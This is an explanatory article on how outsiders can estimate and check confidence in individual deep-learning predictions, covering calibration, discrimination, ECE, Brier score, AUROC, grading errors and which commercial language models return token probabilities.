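# Third-party confidence estimates for individual deep-learning predictions, and when to trust them

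## What a confidence estimate is and who can make one

A confidence estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that a particular output of a model is correct. A deep-learning model is a neural network with many layers that learns its task from examples. It might diagnose a skin lesion from a photograph, forecast default from a row of a bank's records, or answer a question in English with a paragraph of text. Such a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong in particular cases, and a wrong output often looks just like a right one. Anyone who acts on the outputs can therefore use a confidence estimate for each one.

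Many people who need a confidence estimate did not build the model. They buy its answers through an interface or audit someone else's system, and they see little or nothing of the model's inner workings. The problem is to determine how confident such an outsider can be in the model's next answer, and on what evidence.

In this field, a prediction is any answer a model gives for a particular case, whether or not it concerns the future. A marking rule determines whether the answer is correct or incorrect. An image classifier's answer is usually correct if its label matches the one experts gave. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a forecast of default was right. Free text is harder to mark because the same fact can be worded in many ways and an answer may be half right, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as correct. A confidence estimate is an estimate of how likely the answer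 is to be correct under a given rule, so two estimators that use different rules can disagree without either being mistaken.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, write the quantity as

η(q, r) = P(Y = 1 | Q = q, R = r),

where q is the question, r the model's response, and Y equals 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. They separate this from a looser kind of number, which they call a heuristic score. A score only has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It may run from 0 to 40 or from minus infinity to zero, and a user can still set a threshold and ignore every answer that falls below it. A score of 12 does not tell the user how often answers like this one are right, though, and that is what someone needs who has to weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of a delay.

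### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, an estimator has assigned a confidence to each, and someone has since marked each answer right or wrong.

| Confidence reported | Answers | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 77% |

A confidence estimator is calibrated if each confidence value it reports equals the share of predictions given that value that are correct. Formally, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p that the estimator f reports, where X is the estimator's input. The estimator in the table is not calibrated. Its confidence is too high in the first two rows and too low in the third, and it averages 0.82, while the accuracy of the predictions is 0.77.

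Now suppose a different estimator replaces it and reports 0.77 for every answer. Of the 1,000 answers, 770 are right, so this constant estimator is perfectly calibrated on this sample. Mbacke and colleagues give the general case, in which a constant equal to the overall rate of correct answers satisfies the definition. But such an estimator is useless to anyone who has to choose between answers. A user who can act on only 600 of them could take the 600 rated 0.95 in the table and get 540 right. With the constant estimator, the user has to pick blindly and can expect about 462 right.

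The missing property is discrimination, which is how well the estimates rank right answers above wrong ones. The estimator in the table has some discrimination because the share of right answers rises with the reported confidence, although the shares in the two lower rows are close. An estimator can also discriminate without being calibrated. If this one halved all its numbers, the ranking would not change and the user would pick the same 600 answers, but their reported confidence would be 0.475, and a user who took that figure literally would think they were more likely wrong than right.

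So the two properties need separate checks. Mbacke and colleagues argue that all this work should aim for confidence because it can be used for everything a heuristic score can, including deciding when to withhold an answer, and also supports decisions about costs. In practice that holds only if the confidence keeps the score's ranking, which the constant confidence in their own example does not.

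### Provider, estimator and user

The provider runs the model, the estimator makes the confidence estimate, and the user decides whether to act on the prediction. One organisation may fill more than one of these roles. A bank fills all three when it trains a model, estimates the confidence of its predictions, and uses them to decide on loans. Arrangements are more interesting when the estimator is not the provider.

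Most obviously, that someone is the customer who buys the predictions, and who has something the provider usually lacks, namely cases from the intended use whose right answers are known. It can also be an independent service that sells estimates for other companies' models, or an auditor who has to report whether a system is fit for its purpose. (Whether a provider's own figure deserves belief when the provider profits from a high one is a separate matter, with a section of its own.)

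This arrangement predates today's language models. *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020) describes an analyst who buys a service that labels text as positive or negative and wants to use it on her own kind of text. She does not know what kind of model the service uses or what data it was trained on. The paper also describes a company that built a model for one customer and wonders whether it can sell it to others in a different field. The company can see every weight in the model, but it is still an outsider because it does not know the new customers' data.

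Their remedy is a wrapper, a second model that needs no access to the first model's internals. The bought service returns a probability for each class. The wrapper keeps those probabilities as the average and trains a small network, which takes the same text as input, to produce one further number, β. The class probabilities multiplied by β become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The smaller β is, the more widely draws from this distribution scatter around the probabilities the service reported. The scatter gives an uncertainty score, and the analyst discards the answers with the highest scores. The score can rank answers, but turning it into a probability of being right would take another step. The method also requires the service to return probabilities along with its answer, a condition that was easy to meet with a 2020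 classifier but has since become harder.

### What the estimator can see

Access decides which methods are open to an outsider.

| Access | What the estimator can use |
| --- | --- |
| Answers only | The model's stated confidence, if it is a language model and the estimator can put a question to it; a separate model that predicts correctness from the input and the answer; the record on similar past cases |
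| Repeated answers | Agreement among several answers to the same question, or to reworded or slightly altered versions of it |
| Output probabilities | The probability of the chosen class, or the spread over all classes; for text, the probabilities of the words in the answer |
| Internal activations or weights | A classifier trained on the model's internal representations; further training of the model itself to improve its stated confidence; families of slightly different copies of the model |

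The rows do not form a strict hierarchy. An auditor who receives only a log of last year's predictions cannot query the model again, whereas a customer with a live interface nearly always can, for a fee. The value of repeating a query also depends on the model. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and their disagreement is informative. An ordinary image or tabular classifier returns the same label for the same input every time, so the estimator has to crop the picture or slightly change the numbers to learn anything from a second query.

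The two kinds of model also differ in their output probabilities. An image classifier with ten classes returns ten numbers that add up to one, and the largest can serve as a confidence estimate, though it is often distorted. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which may be tiny even for a correct answer if it could be worded in many other ways.

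Labels are a separate requirement from access. A labelled sample is a set of past predictions from the intended use, each marked right or wrong. It requires no view of the model's insides, and without one nobody can check an estimate made by any method. Mbacke and colleagues observe that most scores for language models claim to need no labels. They reply that nobody should deploy a score without first testing it on a labelled sample, so the labels will exist anyway and might as well be used in the estimate. Their method combines whatever scores the estimator already has with the model's record on similar questions, so it needs no further access, which is about the best an outsider can hope for. The argument is weakest where marking is slow or expensive, as it is for the lender who waits a year.

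### What commercial language models return in late 2026

For language models, the practical question is whether the provider returns token probabilities, usually as logarithms called "logprobs". The documentation and developer forums of three large providers suggest that their newest models mostly return only text.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, still lists an option to return the log probability of each token in the answer. A customer can also request up to 128 answers to one prompt, but pays for the tokens in all of them. Support for log probabilities varies by model. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the logprobs settings from their requests whenever "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works through before it answers, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and GPT-6.1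 Sol do not offer "none", so they give no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. The guide implies, but does not explicitly state, that these models will return logprobs with reasoning off. The probabilities would then apply to an answer produced without reasoning, which may well be a worse answer.

The same instruction covers temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. An estimator who relies on repeated answers from these models can still ask the same question many times, but cannot adjust how much the answers vary.

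Experience with the previous generation of models suggests testing the log-probability field before building anything on it. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers compared requests to several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the log probability of the chosen token. Requests for two or more alternatives at each position worked on GPT-5.1 but produced server errors on GPT-5.2 and 5.4, though a later post reported success with GPT-5.4 and failure with its smaller version. These are users' own trials, and the behaviour evidently changed while they were running them. Older models are only a temporary fallback, because OpenAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on 14 January 2027.

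Anthropic offers a layer that lets customers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the logprobs fields as ignored and limits each request to one answer. Most unsupported fields produce no error, so an estimator who asks for probabilities through this layer receives an answer without them. The estimator can still collect repeated answers by sending separate requests, with the temperature set anywhere between 0 and 1. The page does not cover Anthropic's native interface.

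Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models but no longer offers them in the newest ones. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced them on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and recommended them for classification with a measure of confidence, which is very close to the use considered here. Later, a developer's post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with a message that the model did not support logprobs. Another developer, J_Kvt, wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that the older 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's forum was that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. A forum reply is weaker evidence than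 formal documentation, but this one is consistent with the error message.

An outsider who wants estimates for the strongest commercial models should therefore plan to work from answers alone, repeating queries where the budget allows, and not depend on token probabilities, which the provider can withdraw at any time. But a customer who runs a model with published weights on its own machines is also the provider, and so has every level of access in the table.

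### One answer and the group it belongs to

The probability that a single answer is right can be estimated from different groups of answers. Among all 1,000 answers in the sample, the share that are right is 0.77. Among the 600 that carry 0.95, it is 0.90. Of those 600, 400 concern routine questions, with 380 right, and 200 concern rare ones, with 160 right, so the share for rare questions is 0.80. For an answer that carries 0.95 and concerns a rare question, three estimators could therefore report 0.77, 0.90 and 0.80, and all three could be perfectly calibrated on the same sample.

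Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. An answer belongs to many groups with different shares of right answers, and calibration does not determine which group to use. Narrowing the group as far as possible does not help, because if it contains only this answer, its share is either 1 or 0. The definition that Mbacke and colleagues give has the same problem if read literally, because nothing random remains once the exact question, the exact response and the marking rule are fixed (unless the markers disagree). Their method actually estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), where x is a list of features such as the available scores and the model's record on similar questions. Two answers with the same features get the same number, however different they are in other respects, so the number depends on which features the estimator uses as well as on the answer.

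Some groups are still more useful than others in practice. Splitting by something that matters, such as whether a question is routine or rare, separates stronger answers from weaker ones, and the user can act on the difference. But each split leaves fewer marked cases in each group. In the sample, 50 of the 100 answers at 0.40 were right, which is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 40 to 60 per cent. If those answers were cut into five groups of 20, the shares would be too imprecise to be of much use. A sensible estimator splits on features that plausibly bear on correctness and stops while each group still has enough marked cases to support its estimate.

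After such a check, an estimator who reports 0.90 for a single prediction can claim that about 90 per cent of past answers given 0.90 in the same use were right, and that nothing the estimator looked at distinguishes this answer from those. The user may know something that does. For example, a user who can see that the question is of a rare kind should not accept 0.90 if only 80 per cent of answers to such questions are right. The claim also does not apply to a user who consults the estimate only when an answer looks odd, because odd-looking answers are a different group from the one the estimator checked.

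A single outcome can hardly refute an estimate, because answers given a confidence of 0.95 should be wrong one time in twenty. Sixty wrong answers among 600 would be strong evidence that the estimates are too high, because about 30 are expected at that confidence, and chance alone would almost never double that number in a group this size.

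## How confidence estimates are checked

Evaluators check a confidence estimator by finding out which answers were right and comparing those results with the confidence it reported for each answer. The comparison takes a few lines of code. Most mistakes happen earlier, in choosing the cases and grading the answers.

### Collecting and grading the sample

The test cases should be drawn at random from the intended use, because results on other data often don't carry over. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating a language model's confidence on four public sets of short factual questions. When the models stated their own confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, where the models were much less accurate. Both sets consist of English questions with brief answers,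 and a customer's own cases probably differ more from any public set than these two differ from each other.

The graded answers also have to be a random sample from the intended use. A customer who grades only the answers that led to complaints will greatly overestimate the system's error rate.

Next, someone has to grade the answers using a marking rule fixed in advance. Graders should not see the confidence estimates, since they may check an answer less carefully if its confidence is 0.95. They should also have no stake in the result. A later section covers how to design a check that the provider cannot falsify. Researchers now often use a language model to grade free-text answers. Xia and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

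If any part of a confidence estimator was fitted to labelled cases, the estimator needs to be checked on different cases. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) divided the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, into three parts. They used 20,000 to adjust a classifier's confidence, 5,000 to choose how to group the confidence values, and 25,000 to measure the error remaining in the adjusted confidence.

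When a sample contains several answers to one question, they should all go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Suppose a sample has ten answers to each of 100 questions. Splitting the 1,000 answers at random would put answers to nearly every question on both sides. A correctness predictor (a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is right) can then learn which questions the first model tends to get wrong, and it will do well on the test data but not on new questions. The method of Mbacke and colleagues, which uses the model's record on similar past questions, would find the same question in that record. Reworded copies of a question cause the same problem, as do several photographs of one patient.

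Repeated answers to the same question also make a sample look larger than it is. They tend to be right or wrong together, so ten answers to each of 100 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 1,000 questions.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are right against the reported confidence. Each bin b holds n_b of the n answers, grouped by similar confidence. The bin is plotted as the point (c_b, a_b), where c_b is its mean confidence and a_b is the share of its answers that are right. A calibrated estimator's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation.

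The invented sample of 1,000 answers from the previous section gives three points, (0.95, 0.90), (0.70, 0.60) and (0.40, 0.50). The two points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and the third shows underconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence, not its midpoint, and draws an error bar on each. The standard error of a bin's share of correct answers is √(a_b(1 − a_b)/n_b), which is 0.012, 0.028 and 0.05 for the three bins. The gaps at 0.95 and 0.70 are therefore about 4 and 3.5 standard errors, too large to put down to chance, while the gap at 0.40 is only 2 standard errors.

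A point close to the diagonal can be an average of two groups that lie far from it. Lane describes a variant called the grouping diagram, which splits each bin in two by some feature of the input and plots both parts. In the sample, the point (0.95, 0.90) combines the routine questions, for which a confidence of 0.95 is exactly correct, with the rare ones, for which it is 0.15 too high.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the size of each bin:

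ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |a_b − c_b|.

For the sample, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. The estimator that always reports 0.77 has one bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0.

These checks cover only the answer the model gave. For a classifier with several classes, Lane lists two stricter requirements, that the probability of each class be calibrated separately and that the whole list of probabilities be calibrated jointly. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a system reports a 50 per cent chance of a benign tumour, 10 per cent of an aggressive cancer and 40 per cent of other conditions. A doctor needs the 10 per cent to be accurate too, but a check of the top answer does not test it. If the provider returns only the top class and its probability, an outsider can check only whether that probability is calibrated.

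### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

A lower score is better. An answer with a confidence estimate of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The sample's score is 0.157, compared with 0.177 if every answer is given an estimate of 0.77.

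If all the answers in a bin carry the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms, where a is the overall share of right answers:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b/n)(c_b − a_b)² − Σ_b (n_b/n)(a_b − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second term, which is subtracted, measures discrimination, since it grows as the bins differ more in their share of correct answers. The third depends only on the model's accuracy. For the sample, the sum is 0.0055 − 0.0261 + 0.1771 = 0.1565. Kumar and colleagues combine the last two terms into one, "sharpness", which is 0.151 here.

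The split helps an estimator decide what to work on. Perfect recalibration (fitting a function that corrects the reported numbers) would lower this score by only 0.0055. To get below 0.151, the estimator needs to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the estimator reports p, the expected squared difference is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. Xia and colleagues point out that ECE lacks this property, because uninformative estimators can also reach its minimum. But Brier scores from different samples are not comparable. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, an estimator that always reported 0.95 would score 0.0475, much better than the useful estimator in the example.

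### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with each tie counted as half. The sample has 770 × 230 = 177,100 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 100,800 of them and ties in 56,500, so AUROC is (100,800 + 28,250)/177,100, or about 0.73. With a constant estimator, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works just as well for a score that runs from 0 to 40.

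A user who intends to act on some answers and not on others may find a curve of error rate against coverage more useful. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system uses the prediction. For a threshold t,

coverage(t) = (answers with confidence of at least t)/n,

error(t) = (wrong answers with confidence of at least t)/(answers with confidence of at least t).

Lowering t from 1 to 0 traces the curve. In the sample, a user who accepts only the answers at 0.95 gets 60 per cent coverage and a 10 per cent error rate. Adding the answers at 0.70 raises coverage to 90 per cent and the error rate to 20 per cent, and accepting every answer raises them to 100 per cent and 23 per cent. With a perfect ranking, the error rate would stay at zero up to 77 per cent coverage.

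| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate at 60% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sample's estimator | 0.07 | 0.157 | 0.73 | 10% |
| Always 0.77 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.5 | 23% |
| The sample's estimator with every number halved | 0.36 | 0.287 | 0.73 | 10% |

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue for judging the model and the filter together, because the model's accuracy on rejected cases does not affect the system. In their tests on corrupted images of handwritten digits, a classifier was right 76 per cent of the time. Most of the filters they tried raised accuracy on the accepted images above 95 per cent, at a threshold meant to reject about a tenth of correctly classified images under normal conditions.

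They also combine accuracy and coverage into a single score by taking their harmonic mean. On the invented sample, the score is 0.72 at 60 per cent coverage, 0.85 at 90 per cent and 0.87 when the user accepts everything, so choosing the highest score means not filtering at all. That may suit a user for whom a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one, but not a hospital. With the curve, users choose the weighting themselves. A separate section covers the last part of the decision, putting a value on each outcome.

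AUROC can be misleadingly high when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a flag marks 90 of those along with 5 per cent of the right ones. AUROC is 0.925, but only 15 per cent of the 585 flagged answers are wrong, so a reviewer would mostly be checking right answers. Weiss and Tonella recommend average precision for this situation. It averages the share of flagged answers that are wrong across thresholds, weighting each threshold by the additional errors it catches. In this example, average precision is about 0.14.

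### Why ECE depends on the bins and the sample

The invented sample has three bins because its estimator reports only three values. Most estimators report a continuous range, so someone has to choose the bins. They may have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or hold equal numbers of answers. The choice of bins changes the result, sometimes a lot. *Calibrate* (2022), which describes a tool for inspecting reliability diagrams, gives the example of a classifier for breast cancer data whose diagram looked very different with ten bins instead of eight.

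Wide bins make ECE too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If the sample's answers at 0.70 and 0.40 shared a bin, its mean confidence would be 0.625 and its share of right answers 0.575, and ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0.05 with no change in the estimator. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can never raise the true calibration error, only lower it or leave it unchanged. They also construct cases in which the binned error is zero while the true error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.49. In their ImageNet experiment, 15 bins suggested a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (Their measure is the square root of the mean squared gap, but they found the same pattern with ECE.)

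Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. The share of right answers in a bin differs from its long-run value by chance, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these differences accumulate instead of cancelling. Suppose an estimator reports exactly the right values for the three groups, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. Its ECE would still average about 0.02 on 1,000 labels and about 0.05 on 100. So an ECE of 0.07 measured on 100 labels is only weak evidence of miscalibration. Narrow bins make this worse, because each contains fewer answers. Choosing bins therefore means trading one distortion against the other, and published ECEs are hard to compare unless they were computed with the same bins and similar numbers of labels.

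A debiased estimate removes most of the error that comes from small samples. Kumar and colleagues took it from meteorology, where forecasters had met the same problem. The ordinary estimate of the squared calibration error is Σ_b (n_b/n)(c_b − a_b)². The debiased version subtracts from each squared gap the part that chance alone would produce:

Σ_b (n_b/n) · [(c_b − a_b)² − a_b(1 − a_b)/(n_b − 1)].

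On the full sample, this correction lowers the figure only slightly, from 0.0055 to 0.0049. With 100 labels and the same shares (54 of 60, 18 of 30 and 5 of 10 right), the correction is 0.0062, which brings the estimate slightly below zero. Those 100 labels therefore give no evidence that the estimator is miscalibrated, although the diagram would look the same as for the full sample. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) tested this kind of correction on artificial data with a true error of zero, and the debiased estimates were closer to zero than the ordinary ones. The formula applies to the squared error. For ECE itself, Kumar and colleagues offer a correction that worked well in their experiments but has no proof.

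Debiasing does not recover the error that cancels out inside wide bins. One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the estimator to a limited number of distinct values, so that each value is its own bin and no calibration error can cancel inside it. Kumar and colleagues base their recalibration method on this idea.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures calibration error without bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the difference between outcome and confidence, giving the most weight to answers whose confidence is close to that point. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the scale, weighting each by how many answers lie near that point. A fixed rule sets the width of the neighbourhood from the data, so nobody has to choose it. In one of the paper's illustrations, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smooth version is 0.138, with an uncertainty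 of 0.016.

Their main complaint about ECE is that it can jump when the estimates barely change. If the estimator that always reports 0.77 instead reported 0.7701 for right answers and 0.7699 for wrong ones, ECE computed separately for each reported value would rise from 0 to 0.35, because every answer at 0.7701 is right and every answer at 0.7699 is wrong. Binned ECE would stay near 0 unless a bin edge fell at 0.77. The smooth version would also stay near 0, since a tiny adjustment would make the estimator calibrated again. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically where the jumps can occur. Such jumps probably matter less in practice than the choice of bins, since few estimators separate right answers from wrong ones by so small a margin.

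Calibration measures don't provide information about discrimination, and smoothing doesn't add it. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) raises this objection to the smoothed diagrams. In its plots, two recalibration methods were hard to tell apart until the diagram also showed sharpness.

### How many labels a check needs

For an estimator that reports B distinct values, Kumar and colleagues show that the ordinary estimate of the squared calibration error needs a number of labels roughly proportional to B, while the debiased estimate needs a number proportional to √B. Going from 10 values to 100 therefore takes about ten times as many labels with the ordinary estimate and about three times as many with the debiased one. With either estimate, detecting a calibration error half as large takes four times as many labels. These results don't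 specify the constants, so a practitioner cannot use them to calculate how many labels are needed.

By ordinary sampling arithmetic, estimating the share a of correct answers in a group to within a margin m, with about 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly 4a(1 − a)/m² labels. If about 90 per cent of the answers are right, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 140 labels, and a margin of 2 points takes 900. If half are right, a margin of 5 points takes 400.

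The number of labels needed therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who will use every answer above one threshold and discard the rest needs the error rate for only that group, and 140 labels from above the threshold may be enough. A full diagram with ten bins, each accurate to 5 points, takes between 1,400 and 4,000 labels. A random sample must be large to include enough answers with rare confidence values. Only a tenth of the answers in the invented sample have a confidence of 0.40, so collecting 400 of them at random means grading about 4,000 answers. Deliberately sampling more answers from that group reduces the total to grade, but any overall figure must then weight them down to their true share.

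The number of wrong answers usually limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. The sample has 230 wrong answers, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.69 to 0.76. With 100 labelled answers, 23 of them wrong, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.84, too wide to choose between most competing methods.

Lane describes the bootstrap, which gives such intervals without a formula. One draws a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times to see how much the results vary. When a question has several answers, one should draw whole questions rather than single answers. Lane also warns against relying on a significance test for calibration. No real estimator is perfectly calibrated, and a large enough sample will always show this, so the size of the gap matters more than whether it differs from zero.

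### What wrong grades do

Graders make mistakes, and collecting more labels does not remove them. Xia and colleagues had two people and a newer model, GPT-5.5, regrade 200 answers that they had relied on GPT-4o to grade. The two people agreed on 93 per cent of the answers. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 93 per cent and with the other on 90 per cent. Where the two people agreed, GPT-4o matched them 94.6 per cent of the time. These were short answers to factual questions, which are among the easiest kinds of free text to grade.

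If a grader marks a random share e of answers incorrectly, a group of answers with true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of a + e(1 − 2a). At e = 0.05, the groups in the sample with true accuracies of 90, 60 and 50 per cent appear to have accuracies of 86, 59 and 50 per cent. Measured ECE rises from 0.07 to about 0.10, and AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.69. A perfectly calibrated estimator would appear to have an ECE of 0.03.

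The distortion is greatest for the answers users most want to trust. With this grader, an answer that is always right appears to be right 95 per cent of the time, so no estimator could justify a confidence of 0.99. Checking a confidence that high requires a grading error well below 1 per cent, which for most free text means using several careful human graders who settle their disagreements.

Grading errors that mostly go in one direction can make an estimator look better than it is. A lenient grader, for example, can make an overconfident estimator look better calibrated. If the grader marks a fifth of the wrong answers as right, perhaps because they are fluent, the apparent shares of correct answers in the sample are 92, 68 and 60 per cent, and ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.044. The worst arrangement is to have the same model answer, estimate its confidence and grade, because a false belief can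 then lead it to give a wrong answer, assign it high confidence and mark it right. Xia and colleagues let GPT-4o grade its own answers. They argue that this does not affect their new measures, which do not use correctness grades. It could well affect the ECE, Brier score and AUROC they report for that model.

To correct for grading errors, a second, more careful grader can mark a random part of the sample, which gives an estimate of the error rate, e. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be misgraded, the true share of right answers is (a′ − e)/(1 − 2e), where a′ is the apparent share. For the apparent 86 per cent, this gives 90 per cent. If one kind of answer is misgraded more often than the other, each needs its own error rate.

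### Rewording and changes of meaning

An estimator can do well on every measure so far while ignoring the answer it is meant to assess. Xia and colleagues show this by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer is right with probability 1 − d. An estimator that reports 1 − d for every answer gets an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. But if a user has two conflicting answers to the same question, it gives both the same confidence.

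They therefore add three measures, none of which needs grades.

- Robustness asks whether confidence holds steady when the instruction changes but the answer does not. They put each question to a model under ten wordings of the instruction, kept the cases where the answer meant the same as under the default wording, and took the standard deviation of the confidence. Robustness is 1 minus the average of these.
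- Stability does the same for differently worded answers to one prompt. They drew ten answers to each question, sorted them by meaning, and took the standard deviation within the largest group.
- Sensitivity asks whether confidence changes when the meaning does. For each question they computed the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest, and compared it with the average difference inside the largest group. The absolute gap between these two averages, taken over all questions, is the sensitivity.

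The experiment tested 11 language models from five families on 1,000 questions from each of the four sets. The open models had between 7 and 123 billion parameters. The ten estimation methods used token probabilities, stated confidence, the models' internal activations or a separately trained classifier. The experiment excluded methods that rely on agreement among repeated answers because they did not fit its design, although outsiders often have few other methods available.

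Averaged over models, robustness ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and stability from 0.89 to 1.00. Sensitivity never exceeded 0.28, and for seven of the ten methods it was 0.08 or lower on every set of questions. P(IK) had the best average ranking over all six measures. It predicts from the question alone whether the model will know the answer, so its sensitivity is zero by design. P(True), which shows the model its own answer and uses the probability the model gives to the word "True", was the most sensitive method on three of the four sets.

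The high robustness scores are less impressive than they look, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the scale effectively starts at 0.5. An average can also hide large swings on individual questions. On a question about the element with the symbol Ti, a Mistral model gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but stated a confidence of 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. Stated confidence was also less robust to rewording the request for confidence (0.913) than to rewording the instruction to answer (0.986).

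Low sensitivity is harder to interpret because two answers can differ in meaning and both be wrong, in which case a good estimator should give both low confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore separated the pairs of answers that differed in correctness from those that did not. The sensitivity of P(True) was 0.35 for pairs that differed in correctness and 0.23 for the rest, so it responds to correctness to some extent. For most of the other methods, the two figures were nearly equal.

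Confidence estimates can also score high on sensitivity when they change in the wrong direction, because the measure ignores direction. In one of their own examples, a Llama model was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It sometimes answered "convex", which is wrong, and sometimes "concave", which is right. It stated a confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer and 0.00 in the right one, yet scored perfectly on both stability and sensitivity.

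The new measures are useful for finding faults before anyone has graded any answers, but they cannot show that an estimator works. A labelled sample allows a more direct test: computing AUROC only over pairs of answers to the same question. In the simulation, this would lower the AUROC of the estimator that reports 1 − d from 0.83 to 0.5.

### Choosing a measure

Different measures can favour different estimators on the same data. On PopQA, Xia and colleagues found that the probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.39, a Brier score of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.84. A score computed from the model's attention layers had an ECE of 0.05, a Brier score of 0.20 and an AUROC of only 0.61. The attention score is better for someone who must use the scores as probabilities without adjusting them. The token probabilities are better for someone who wants to discard the worst answers or has enough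 labels to recalibrate, since recalibration can correct the scale of the scores but can't make a Poor ranking of the answers good.

| What the user wants to know | What to compute |
| --- | --- |
| How often answers marked 0.90 are right | The share right in that group, with its error bar |
| Whether the reported numbers are right on average across the scale | ECE with the bins and number of labels stated, or the debiased or smooth version |
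| Which of two estimators gives the better probabilities | The Brier score of both on the same sample |
| Whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones | AUROC, or average precision if errors are rare |
| How many mistakes remain if the system uses only the most confident 60 per cent | The curve of error rate against coverage |
| Which of several answers to one question to choose | AUROC within questions, or sensitivity if there are no grades |
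| Whether a change in the prompt will upset the estimates | Robustness, including the worst cases |

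## Scores drawn from the model that gave the answer

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. This requires only the model's text output and adds a few tokens to each answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and asked them to reply with the letter of the chosen option and a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a blind guess among four options. It counted refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses at 25. Any check of stated confidence needs a rule for such replies, because dropping them would make models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are.

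The 200 questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7 per cent of the time, and giving a confidence of 0.827 for every answer would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so not every model is overconfident.

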